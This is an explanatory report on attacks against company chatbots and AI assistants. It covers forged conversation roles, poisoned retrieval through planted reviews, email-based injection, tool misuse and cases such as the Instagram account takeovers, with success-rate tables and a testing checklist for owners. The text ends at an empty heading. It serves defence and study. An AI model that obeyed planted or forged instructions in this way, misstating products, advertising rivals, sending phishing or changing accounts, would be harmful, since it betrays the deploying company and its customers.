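# Attacks on company chatbots and AI assistants that cause reputational or financial harm

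## How company assistants work and what attackers want from them

Many companies now use assistants, which are chatbots or agents built on large language models, to answer customers and staff. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it is given. Assistants describe products, track orders and book appointments, and some can also change account details or send email. The deploying company is the organisation that runs the assistant and is responsible for it. It usually rents the model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and pays by the token, a unit of text that can be a word or part of one.

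The assistant works in the company's name and at the company's expense, but outsiders supply much of the text that shapes its replies. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied this on ordinary websites in *When AI Meets the Web*. They analyzed 17 ready-made chatbot plugins installed on more than 10,000 public sites, and built a simulated shop assistant from 35 of a real water bottle maker's product pages.

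### One question, from the chat box to the bill

Suppose a shopper on that site types "Tell me about this water bottle". The assistant's software first assembles a context, which is all the text the model gets for this one reply. The context begins with the system prompt, the deploying company's standing instructions. Staff with access to the settings write it, often by lightly editing a supplier's template. Kaya and colleagues extracted the system prompts of 219 live chatbots and found that 76% were minor variations on stock templates and 97% contained an instruction to turn away questions outside the chatbot's job.

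Next, the software adds the conversation so far, which it must send each time because the model retains nothing between replies. Every message carries a role, a label (system, user, assistant or tool) that marks who it comes from and how much authority it has. The shopper should be able to write only under the user role. Eight of the 17 plugins, on about 8,000 websites, broke this rule by accepting the history from the visitor's browser with each request without checking it. A visitor could edit the request to invent earlier replies from the assistant and, on seven of the eight, add messages under the system role. After the researchers reported the flaw, the supplier of the most widely used plugin moved the history to its own servers. The train operator Eurostar's chatbot had a related weakness, according to Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk*.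 It checked only the newest message for safety, so a visitor could send a harmless message and alter it afterwards.

The software then looks for facts about the bottle. It searches the company's knowledge base, a store of documents and web pages, and copies the closest matching passages into the context. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the simulated shop, each passage was 600 tokens long and overlapped the next by 300. The company fills the knowledge base, but sometimes with text that other people wrote. Fifteen of the plugins offered automatic scrapers that collected the visible text of a page, including customer reviews. The researchers tested chatbots on 100 randomly chosen shopping sites, and 13 could recount details from customer reviews. Anyone who can post a review on such a site can get text into another customer's conversation with the chatbot.

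If the shopper asks about stock or delivery, the model may call a tool, which is a function such as a web search or an order lookup. The model produces the tool's name and inputs, ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. By April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin gained tools, 144 of its chatbots had them switched on, 42 with functions the site owners had written. The result contains whatever the source contains, so a web search brings in text written by the owners of the pages it finds. Strangers can also add text to bank records. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test by their security firm in which a €0.02 transfer carried instructions in its description field. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant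 loaded those instructions along with the other records, and a phishing attack reached the recipient through the assistant.

Only the model writes the reply, using everything in its context. Afterwards the software may log the exchange, email a transcript, or save a fact about the shopper, and each of these lets people in the conversation leave content that remains after it ends. The model's developer charges for the tokens in the context as well as those in the reply, so each turn costs more as the conversation grows. An attacker can deliberately run up this bill, which is known as denial of wallet.

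### Why the model mixes up instructions and data

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models may never have such a fix, because they have no separate channels for instructions and data. A model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. He calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that has privileges an attacker lacks and that the attacker can get to misuse them with a well-placed sentence.

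Exploiting this is called prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, a user's message makes the assistant depart from the deploying company's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material the assistant reads, such as a review or a payment description, and take effect while it serves an innocent user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, treat both kinds as one class of attack. The difference matters to the deploying company because, after an indirect attack, the person in the chat log is a victim and the attacker may never have opened the chat.

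Model developers mainly use roles to determine which instructions an assistant should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published description of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules above the deploying company's instructions, and those above the user's. (It calls the deploying company the "developer"; Anthropic uses "operator".) Tool results and quoted text have no authority by default. In one example, a company tells its shop assistant not to give free shipping. The assistant's context also contains a customer's saved preferences, which include a thank-you line at the end of each reply and any shipping discount the customer requests. The company lets these preferences affect only style, so the assistant should include the thank-you and refuse the discount.

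Developers train models to respect this order. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models on conversations in which a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked instruction conflict, and rewarding them for obeying the higher one. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training raised a small 2025 model's average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

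Training a model to prefer instructions from trusted sources is still weaker protection than a barrier that blocks other instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of text. The researchers trained simple classifiers on identical passages under different role labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. In real conversations, the classifiers also responded to style. Text that sounded like a user's request registered as one even when its label marked it as a tool result. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The main experiments used models from 2025, so the rates describe older models, but the finding explains why correctly labeling text does not ensure that a model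 treats it according to its source.

More recent measurements show large differences between models. In July 2026, *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. On average, they followed the system prompt's rules over the user's instructions 84.6% of the time, and the user's task over instructions in tool results 69.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction planted in a tool result, while Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model, resisted 5.4%.

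The averages also depend on what the attacker wants. Models followed rules about permitted topics, naming competitors and disparagement in 93.8% of cases. They resisted instructions in a tool result to misreport the facts only 45.4% of the time, which is worrying for an assistant that describes products. These scenarios used fixed templates with a single user message, so the results probably overstate how well models resist a real attacker, who can rephrase and try again. Models still handle conflicts between two whole goals poorly, according to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026).

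This training doesn't help if the assistant's software applies the wrong label. Kaya and colleagues found that seven of the plugins they examined inserted scraped web text under the system role, giving a customer's review the same rank as the company's instructions. In their simulation, placing such text under a role other than the tool role made indirect attacks up to five times as successful.

### What counts as corruption

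In the rest of this report, "corrupted" describes an assistant when someone has deliberately changed what it says, does or costs in a way that harms the company deploying it. Three related problems can look much the same from the outside.

Models can give false answers without being attacked. If the shopper asks about the bottle and gets an invented capacity, the company may still be liable. A test of the recruiting service Jack & Jill is a borderline case. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* reports that the security startup Codewall had an automated agent talk to the service's voice assistant for 28 rounds. The assistant made a good deal up, and when the agent posed as Donald Trump, it answered "Mr. President". By Codewall's account, the inventions were ordinary errors, since nobody seems to have steered the assistant towards a particular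 falsehood. The "Mr. President" reply came from a deliberate deception and would count as corruption if it had harmed the company.

Data theft copies information without changing the assistant's behaviour. Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey, was also a Codewall target. The case is hard to classify because the startup reported both read and write access to a database of 46.5 million chat messages. Reading the messages would be theft, while using the write access to change the assistant's answers would be corruption, which Codewall did not report doing. McKinsey confirmed the flaw, fixed it within a day and said its investigation found no unauthorised access to client data.

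Jailbreaking means getting a model past its developer's safeguards. Kaya and colleagues write that jailbreaking involves two parties, the developer and the user, while prompt injection adds a third, the company that built the application. Someone who jailbreaks a general chatbot out of curiosity has done nothing to a deploying company. But Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes how people got past the shopping limits of Amazon's retail assistant, Rufus, in late 2025 and early 2026. Some wanted a free general-purpose model, and researchers obtained a list of places to acquire dangerous chemicals. Both uses are corruption under the definition above. The users had their own aims, but Amazon paid for the computing and its name was on the output.

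### Who attacks, and whether they have done it

Pranksters want a screenshot. In the best-known example, a visitor talked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into "agreeing" to sell a car for a dollar. A prankster does not need a working attack, however. In spring 2026, posts claimed that customer-service bots at McDonald's and Chipotle were writing computer code for free, and the McDonald's story drew 1.6 million views by one count. A source familiar with McDonald's internal investigation told Fast Company that it had found no evidence of the exploit. Chipotle said the viral post about its bot was Photoshopped and that the bot did not use generative AI. A company therefore has to find out whether its assistant produced the words in a screenshot before apologising for them.

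Some people do use company chatbots for free computing, as Rufus shows, and smaller firms face the problem too. In November 2026, Brejlová reported in *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* that a security specialist in Prague had shown how simple customer chatbots can replace paid AI services. The most popular website chatbot plugin now comes with instructions that explicitly forbid coding, probably because customers complained about this kind of abuse.

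Fraudsters have done the most serious damage on record. The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta's own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026) describes how attackers asked Meta's support assistant to link a new email address to someone else's account. The assistant sent the verification code to the new address, then offered a password reset. The cosmetics retailer Sephora and others lost control of their accounts before Meta fixed the flaw. The newspaper calls this prompt injection, though the attackers did little more than ask for the change. The deeper fault was that the assistant could change an account without proof of ownership.

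There is less evidence of attacks by competitors. Kaya and colleagues simulated a rival bottle maker whose comment on a product page made the shop's assistant search for the rival's brand and show the links, but they did not find a company doing this. Hidden advertising for commercial gain does exist outside customer assistants. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a package called Haiou, which people install to jailbreak OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The package rewrites the agent's stored instructions so that it advertises a third party's service.

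Attackers could extort a company by threatening to corrupt its assistant, but there is no clear public case of this. The closest is a misunderstanding involving researchers who had found flaws in Eurostar's chatbot. They followed up on their unanswered report without making any threat, and the company's head of security replied that some would call it blackmail.

Insiders can tamper with parts of a company assistant that outsiders mostly cannot reach. Hector notes in *Mapping attacks on generative AI to business impact* that only a malicious employee, or someone who has gained equivalent access, can tamper with training data kept inside a company. A person needs only a login to change a system prompt. In May 2025 the AI company xAI acknowledged that someone had made an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, directing Grok to give a set response on a political topic.

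### Where attackers can write, and what can follow

An assistant's tools appear twice in the table because an attacker can plant text in what a tool returns and can also influence what a tool does. As an example of influencing what a tool does, Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire used a common transcript feature to send phishing messages from companies' own addresses.

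| Place | Who can write there | Harm that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Any visitor | Embarrassing replies, unauthorised promises, free computing, a larger bill |
| Conversation history, if the software accepts it unchecked | A visitor who edits the request | The same, with fewer attempts, because forged messages carry more authority |
| Knowledge base | Staff; customers, if it includes reviews or comments | False product facts or a rival's advertising shown to innocent customers |
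| Tool results | Owners of web pages, senders of payments or messages | Phishing inside the company's own app |
| Details passed to a tool | A visitor, through the chat | Fraudulent email from the company's address, accounts handed to strangers |
| Saved memory | People in earlier conversations, authors of documents the assistant read | Bias or false facts that persist from one conversation to the next |
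| System prompt | Staff, suppliers, intruders with a login | Altered replies to every customer at once |
| Training data | Insiders; outsiders, if the data comes from public sources | Unwanted behaviour built into the model |

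## Manipulating an assistant through its own chat window

Anyone who can open a company's chat box can try to manipulate its assistant, and in the best-known cases people did so with ordinary sentences. The harm depended largely on what the assistant could do besides write. An assistant without tools can embarrass its company or appear to promise something, while one that can change accounts or send email can do damage before any employee reads the conversation.

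### Embarrassing words

In a screenshot attack, a user gets an assistant to write something off-topic, comic or insulting to its own company and publishes a screenshot of it. No other customer receives the reply, so the harm comes entirely from the publicity.

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, could not get the parcel company DPD's chatbot to connect him with a human, so he asked it for a joke instead, Fortune (2024) reports. In the same conversation, the chatbot swore at him, wrote a poem about how terrible DPD was and called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". His post about it drew nearly two million views, according to Digital Trends. DPD blamed an error that followed a system update and immediately switched off the AI part of the chat, according to HCAMag's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'*.

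Beauchamp needed only simple requests. General-purpose models write mocking poems when asked, and usually only the deploying company's restrictions stop them from mocking the company. DPD did not say what the update had changed, but if its explanation is right, a routine software change undid a restriction that had worked until then. A company that tests its assistant only at launch would miss such a failure.

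Some assistants still comply with requests that are only slightly less direct. Brejlová describes a demonstration by Chema Alonso, a Spanish security researcher and a vice-president at the internet company Cloudflare, on a comics shop's chatbot. It refused when he asked openly for help with programming. When he attached the same request to a question about choosing a comic, it wrote the code in COBOL, an old business programming language. Alonso says the method works fairly often, depending on the model and the wording. It probably works because the assistant, or a filter in front of it, judges the message as a whole, and a message that is half about comics passes. Alonso complains that companies monitor the questions but neglect the answers. In this case, a simple check on outgoing messages could have caught the code.

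### False promises and slanted advice

According to Upworthy, Chris White, a software engineer shopping for a car in 2023, noticed that ChatGPT powered the chat window of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. He asked the chatbot for some Python code and posted the result. Other people then flooded the site. One of them, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling the offer legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a 2024 Tahoe, which sells for more than $76,000, and the chatbot accepted as instructed.

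This is a very simple direct prompt injection. Bakke's first message read like an instruction from the assistant's operators, and the model applied it to the rest of the conversation. After that, Bakke only had to make an offer. The dealership did not honour the deal. It shut the chatbot down and later brought back a version that apparently no longer negotiates.

The chatbot had no power to sell anything, so the "deal" was only text, and nobody could reasonably have believed that the offer of a one-dollar car was real. If a user obtained a modest discount or a longer return period in the same way, the company would find it harder to dismiss as a joke.

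An assistant can also give slanted advice. Researchers at the security company Tenable got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to suggest Pepsi as a healthier alternative to Coca-Cola. Tenable's *Amazon Rufus AI* also reports that Rufus revealed its system prompt and explained how someone underage could buy alcohol. For a retailer, the Pepsi answer is in some ways more awkward than the other two, because it looks like normal shopping advice and a customer would have no reason to question it.

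Tenable's researchers changed only what Rufus told them in their own sessions. They did not plant text in reviews or product descriptions, where it could reach other shoppers, because that could have harmed people and would have broken Amazon's rules. Their test therefore showed that users can steer Rufus for themselves, but left open whether a brand could steer it for everyone else. Tenable reported the problem to Amazon on 20 August 2024. Amazon replied that it already knew, and the flaw was still open when Tenable published, despite several updates to Rufus. According to Fast Company, people were still getting past the assistant's shopping limits in early 2026.

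### Instagram accounts handed to strangers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending its AI support assistant, which could reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. Attackers soon took over Instagram accounts by asking the assistant to link a new email address. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which the attacker first used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the account owner's home town. The attacker then started a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant.

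In a video described in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, the attacker gives the username and a new address, promises to send the code and says thank you. The attacker does not claim special authority or try to override the assistant's rules.

The attacks went on for more than six weeks. They began on 17 April, were discovered on 31 May and affected 20,225 people, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents showing that about 34,000 accounts were affected. Attackers got into 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The victims included Sephora, the home security company SimpliSafe and a senior Space Force official. Some attackers posted political messages, while others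 wanted short usernames, which can be resold. Hackers claimed to have taken usernames worth more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security.

### Prompt injection or a missing identity check?

According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, locked-out users could ask the assistant to send a reset link to their email address. Meta writes that the tool "functioned as intended", but that a bug in a separate piece of code meant the system did not properly check whether the address belonged to the account. If this is right, the attackers' messages did not make the assistant depart from Meta's instructions, and The Indian Express was wrong to call the attack prompt injection.

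Meta has a commercial reason to clear its AI of blame because, as Isaac and Tan note, it was launching a customer-service agent for other businesses at about the same time. Meta has not published the assistant's instructions. If they required it to confirm ownership first, talking it out of doing so would count as prompt injection. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots, like human support staff, are eager to help and vulnerable to persuasion. But the request in the video contained hardly any persuasion, which makes Meta's explanation the more likely one.

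The attack did not depend on confusing the language model. The model made the service convenient to use, but by Meta's description, a web form with one box for the username and another for an email address would have sent strangers the same links if it had been connected to the same faulty code.

The two diagnoses suggest different repairs. A company that blames prompt injection will probably look for a more resistant model, a stricter system prompt or a filter for suspicious messages. These can lower the attack success rate, but they would have done little here, because the attackers wrote just what a real locked-out customer might write. If the company instead blames a missing check, it will add ordinary code that compares the address with the account's records and refuses to send the link if they do not match, regardless of what anyone writes in the chat.

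The check in code would also stop a real prompt injection, so a company can install it before settling the argument. The Instagram attacks offer some support for this, because the hackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login.

However, account recovery is hard to secure in this way because some people need it after losing access to their old email address, and a strict comparison would turn them away. They need another way to prove ownership, or a trained person to decide. Meta also has a reason to keep automating this work. It told Isaac and Tan that its new support agents had helped raise the number of users recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% in a year.

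According to its letter, Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and promised to fix the check before relaunching. According to the internal documents, Meta decided to pause only one experiment with password recovery by chat and leave all other products running. Both accounts may be true if the experiment was the only route to the faulty code. Later in the year, Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* reported that the function was due to reach more countries.

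### Email from the company's own address

Other companies make similar mistakes about identity. Inti De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs programmes that pay researchers for finding security flaws. He spent a few weekends in 2026 testing customer-service assistants, work that earned more than $50,000 in rewards. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the methods.

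The simplest attack uses a feature of many chat windows, an offer to email the visitor a transcript. An attacker gets the assistant to write a phishing message, or types one into the chat, and has the transcript sent to a victim from the company's real email address. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that most security teams would treat this finding as merely informative. It deserves more attention because customers learn to trust that address and the fraud carries the company's name.

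The risk grows when the assistant also reads incoming email. One assistant let customers continue a chat by email and recognised them by the "From" line, which a sender can fake. De Ceukelaire emailed it in a victim's name and got it to send the victim a phishing message from the support address. If such an assistant can also look up bills or change a profile, an attacker can give it orders while posing as the customer. In some cases De Ceukelaire could also read the confidential answer by adding another address to the CC line of the forged email.

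Standard checks against forged email do not always prevent this. A message can carry more than one sender address, and the mail system may verify one while the assistant looks up the account that belongs to another. Attackers can also exploit out-of-office replies. The attacker emails a customer while posing as the company's support address and puts an instruction in the subject line. The customer's mail server automatically replies to the real support address and repeats the subject, so the assistant receives a genuine email from the customer's account containing an instruction the customer never wrote.

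De Ceukelaire also got around a limit on guessing verification codes. The assistant counted attempts for each email address, but the same address can be written in more than one valid way, so a different spelling allowed three more guesses at a code for the same account. As in the Meta case, the fault was in ordinary software around the model.

Faults of this kind existed before AI assistants. In October 2025, Krebs on Security's *Email Bombs Exploit Lax Authentication in Zendesk* described floods of abusive messages sent through the help desks of companies that replied to requests without first confirming the requester's email address. An AI assistant makes this weakness more useful to attackers because they can also influence the text of the reply and perhaps trigger a tool.

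Another of De Ceukelaire's attacks falsified the record of a conversation. Some support systems display quoted lines in an email as earlier messages in the thread, so an attacker can type a fake quotation in which a staff member approves a refund. In this attack, the system displayed the quotation as a real approval, and the agent went ahead with a $4,200 refund.

### Forging the conversation history

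The unchecked conversation histories that Kaya and colleagues found in eight website plugins allowed a more general version of this forgery. A forged system message defeats the model's training in the following way:

1. The visitor's browser prepares a list of earlier messages, each with a role label. The attacker adds an instruction to the list and labels it as a system message.
2. The plugin's server adds the company's real system prompt and sends everything to the model's developer. The developer's service receives a normal request from a paying customer.
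3. The service turns each role label into a marker in the sequence of tokens. The forged instruction gets the same kind of marker as the company's own.
4. The model has learned to put system messages above user messages. It now finds two system messages that disagree, and the forged one looks like a newer instruction from the company.

The model may be applying its training correctly at this point, since it was trained to trust the system role and has no reliable way to identify who wrote the text. Kaya and colleagues call this a distribution shift, meaning that the training did not cover this kind of input. The training examples showed users trying to overrule the system prompt from the user role, so changing the one token that names the role takes the attack outside those examples.

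An attacker can also forge messages under the assistant role. The model then treats the attacker's text as its own earlier output.

Kaya and colleagues tried a harmless form of the attack on 300 randomly chosen live websites that used the most popular plugin. When they simply asked the chatbots for their system prompts, 1% complied. A forged system message raised this to 56% and a forged assistant message to 55%. At least one method worked on 73% of the sites.

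They then ran controlled tests on their simulated water bottle shop with 11 models, five from OpenAI and three each from Anthropic and Google. They wrote three system prompts based on ones they found on real sites. The weakest told the assistant to be a positive sales agent and set no strict limits. A stricter one prohibited tasks unrelated to its job, and the strictest also explicitly prohibited coding. The researchers placed the attacker's instruction under each available role and ran every combination ten times. Anthropic's and Google's models accept only one system message, so the tests with forged system messages cover only OpenAI's five models.

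In the off-topic test, the attacker wanted a short Python program. In the tool test, the assistant could post notices to the workplace messaging service Slack, and its instructions named the channel and the topics. The attacker tried to make it post a malicious link in a channel that the whole company reads, which could expose staff to phishing. These are the average success rates:

| Attacker's goal and system prompt | Forged system message (5 models) | Forged assistant message (11 models) | Ordinary user message (11 models) |
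|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic code, weak prompt | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| Off-topic code, unrelated tasks prohibited | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Off-topic code, coding prohibited by name | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Tool misuse, weak prompt | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| Tool misuse, unrelated tasks prohibited | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| Tool misuse, coding prohibited by name | 60% | 71% | 37% |

A clear system prompt helped a great deal against off-topic requests. Ordinary user messages never succeeded once the prompt prohibited unrelated tasks. Even under the weak prompt, they succeeded only against two of Google's models, and ten of the eleven successes were against one of them. Forged messages still worked against the strictest prompt, though much less often.

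The stricter prompts did not reduce tool misuse, probably because posting notices was part of the assistant's job, so a rule against unrelated tasks did not clearly apply. The success rate for forged system messages rose from 30% to 60%, but this is weak evidence that strict prompts cause harm. With five models and ten runs each, a single model that switches from always refusing to always complying raises the average by 20 points.

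The averages for tool misuse also hide large differences between developers. Ordinary user messages succeeded every time against Google's models, about a third of the time against Anthropic's and almost never against OpenAI's. Attackers therefore almost always had to forge the role to succeed against OpenAI's models, but never had to against Google's. Anthropic's models resisted forged requests for off-topic code better than OpenAI's did, so a company cannot choose a model by its record on one kind of attack alone.

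All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are out of date. Newer models resist many attacks much better. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them failed. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks worked against its newer models in its coding agent. But these attackers could only write in emails or other material that the agent read. They could not give their text the authority of a system message, so the results do not show how current models respond to forged roles.

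Other research that Willison discusses suggests that forgery is still a problem. Developers return a model's private reasoning to customers in encrypted blocks, which customers send back in later requests. In 2026, researchers found that they could insert a block from one conversation into another. Models were much more likely to follow an instruction when it appeared in what looked like their own reasoning. The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported the problem to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

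### How to check a deployment

An owner can look for most of these weaknesses with a web browser and two test accounts. If an outside supplier runs the chatbot, the owner should get the supplier's permission first and use a test copy where possible.

The history check takes a few minutes. The tester sends the chatbot two messages and uses the browser's developer tools to read the request that carried the second. If the request contains only the new message and an identifier for the conversation, the server probably stores the history. If it also contains the first exchange, the tester changes a harmless detail in the chatbot's earlier reply, such as the colour of a product, resends the request and asks what the chatbot said. A chatbot that repeats the altered detail accepts forged history. The tester then adds a harmless system message, such as an instruction to end each reply with a particular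 word, to see whether the chatbot also accepts forged roles. The supplier can fix the problem by storing the history on its server or signing each message so that the server can detect changes.

The same tools may reveal other secrets. Kaya and colleagues found four plugins that exposed the system prompt in plain text. Another plugin, on more than 130 websites, exposed the key to the company's account with the model's developer. Anyone who copies the key can spend the company's credit.

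None of the eight vulnerable plugins showed forged messages in their dashboards when the researchers tested them, so a clean record there doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe. Companies that have their own account with the model's developer may be able to see the full requests in that account's logs, while others have to ask the plugin's supplier. An update may not fix the problem either. One supplier told the researchers that some of its customers' workflows relied on altering messages, and it added a warning to the log without fixing the vulnerability.

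The tester can check what the assistant will say by asking for something off-topic, first openly and then as part of a genuine product question. The tester should also ask for an unauthorised discount and for a comparison with a rival. Each request needs several attempts, since a model that refuses nine times may comply on the tenth. These tests are worth repeating after every change to the model, the system prompt or the plugin.

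Tools need a separate test. For each one, the owner should find out how the software decides whose account to act on. It should use the customer's login, never a name or email address typed into the chat. The tester logs in to one test account and tries to change a second one through the chat. A developer then sends the same request directly to the tool, bypassing the model. If the direct request succeeds, only the model's refusals protect customers, and the company needs to repair the tool even if the assistant refused in the chat.

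Finally, the tester should ask the chatbot to send a transcript to a mailbox not linked to the logged-in account. If the assistant answers email, the tester can also email it from one mailbox under the name of another and ask for account details. The tester can then set up an automatic out-of-office reply with a harmless request in its subject line to see whether the assistant acts on messages that no customer wrote.

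## Planting text that the assistant will read

An attacker can also manipulate an assistant without chatting with it, by planting text where the assistant looks for information. A customer review, a seller's product description or a page on an unrelated website may be enough. A single piece of planted text can affect every customer whose question leads the assistant to read it.

### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

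*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The retrieval condition is that the assistant's software selects the passage for the attacker's target question. The generation condition is that the passage then leads the model to give the attacker's answer.

A planted passage must be retrieved and must also lead the model to give the false answer, and these requirements can conflict. A typical retriever converts the question and every passage in the knowledge base into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It then selects the few passages closest to the question. A passage that only repeats the question will be very close to it but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one resembling the question and one supporting the false answer. They wrote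 the second part so that a model would give the false answer if it saw nothing else, which makes that answer more likely when genuine passages are present too.

In their best-known test, the researchers added five texts for each question they targeted to a knowledge base of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The model gave the false answer to 97% of those questions, although the simulated attacker could not see the knowledge base or try out the retriever or the model. The size of the knowledge base gave little protection because a planted passage competes only with others on the same subject. The models were from the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, so the 97% figure is out of date, but the two conditions still apply.

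Five planted passages can displace most of the genuine ones when a retriever returns only a handful. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one passage per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks. This matters for a shop because posting one review is much easier than posting five.

Later work also measured the two conditions separately. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) planted fake reviews promoting an invented tour company. They tested two retrievers, one that matched keywords and one that compared embeddings. For two kinds of travel service, each retriever searched nine or ten review pages, two of which contained some fake reviews. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then answered 50 questions about each service from the retrieved pages.

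| Retriever | Pages retrieved | Questions for which a poisoned page was retrieved | Attacker's company recommended when that happened | Attacker's company recommended overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 1 | 59% | 62% | 30% |
| Keywords | 3 | 89% | 66% | 57% |
| Keywords | 5 | 98% | 51% | 50% |
| Embeddings | 1 | 1% | too few to measure | 1% |
| Embeddings | 3 | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Embeddings | 5 | 70% | 49% | 31% |

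(The percentages do not multiply exactly because each is an average over the two services.) The results varied mainly because of retrieval. Once a poisoned page reached the model, the model usually recommended the attacker's company about half the time or more, but the share of questions that retrieved such a page ranged from 1% to 98%. The collections were tiny, and retrieving five pages took in about half of each one, so a real knowledge base might give lower figures. A company should still measure both how often planted text is retrieved and how often the model then acts on it, because a low overall rate may only mean that the retriever missed the text.

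### A review that advertises a rival

A review on a product's own page is more likely to reach the assistant, because software that looks up the product may retrieve the review along with the genuine description. Kaya and colleagues tested this on the water bottle shop they had simulated from 35 product pages. The attacker posted a comment under one bottle. It began with the product's name, to help retrieval, and then gave the assistant a new rule for when to use its web search tool.

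An innocent shopper then asked about the bottle. The attack succeeded if the assistant searched the web for Hydro Flask, a competing brand, and included links from the results in its reply.

The researchers used the same 11 models and three system prompts as in their direct attacks. They also varied how the software inserted the retrieved text. Some plugins append it to the system prompt, while others add it as a separate message under the system, assistant, user or tool role. In half of the tests, tags marked where the retrieved text began and ended. Each combination ran ten times, with these average success rates:

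| Where the retrieved text went | Weak prompt, no tags | Unrelated tasks prohibited, no tags | Unrelated tasks prohibited, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 41% | 35% | 30% |
| Separate system message (OpenAI's 5 models only) | 38% | 24% | 2% |
| User message | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Assistant message | 15% | 10% | 21% |
| Tool message | 13% | 6% | 9% |

The tool role was the safest place overall, as the models' training would suggest, but only one of the 15 plugins that scraped websites used it. Tags helped a lot in a separate system message but little elsewhere, and under the assistant role they coincided with a higher attack success rate.

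The 41% in the first row is an average of very different results. With the weak prompt and no tags, the attack never worked on six of the models, worked half the time on GPT-4.1, and worked at least 90% of the time on the other four. The vulnerable models were mostly the larger, more capable ones. Kaya and colleagues suggest that these models are better at following whatever the system prompt contains, including a stranger's comment that the software pasted into it. A company that upgrades its model without changing the plugin could therefore make this attack easier.

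As with the direct attacks, these rates describe models from 2025 or earlier. In the July 2026 benchmark by McCauley and colleagues, some newer models resisted planted instructions well. But that benchmark labelled tool results correctly, so it does not show what happens when a plugin gives a review the same rank as the company's own instructions. In a comparison test by Zendel and colleagues, reviews containing instructions still got four models in use in 2026 to recommend the attacker's company 66% of the time.

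### How many shops are exposed

Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Customers could submit reviews or comments at 41 of them, and 36 displayed these on product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots about existing reviews, for example why a named customer had complained about a product, and did not plant any of their own. They counted 13 shops as exposed because their chatbots answered with details from the review.

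Thirteen in 100 is probably an underestimate of exposure among these shops. The researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions, and some chatbots that refused to discuss individual customers may still have had access to the reviews. However, the test showed only that reviews reached the chatbot's context, not that a malicious review would have changed its behaviour.

A shop owner can repeat the check in a few minutes by asking the assistant about an odd detail that appears in only one review. If the answer includes the detail, customers can add text to the assistant's knowledge base. The owner may have trouble finding a malicious review, because 13 of the 15 plugins did not show retrieved text in their dashboards. Someone investigating a strange reply would see the innocent customer's question and the assistant's answer, but not the retrieved passage that the answer drew on.

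### Falsehoods that contain no instruction

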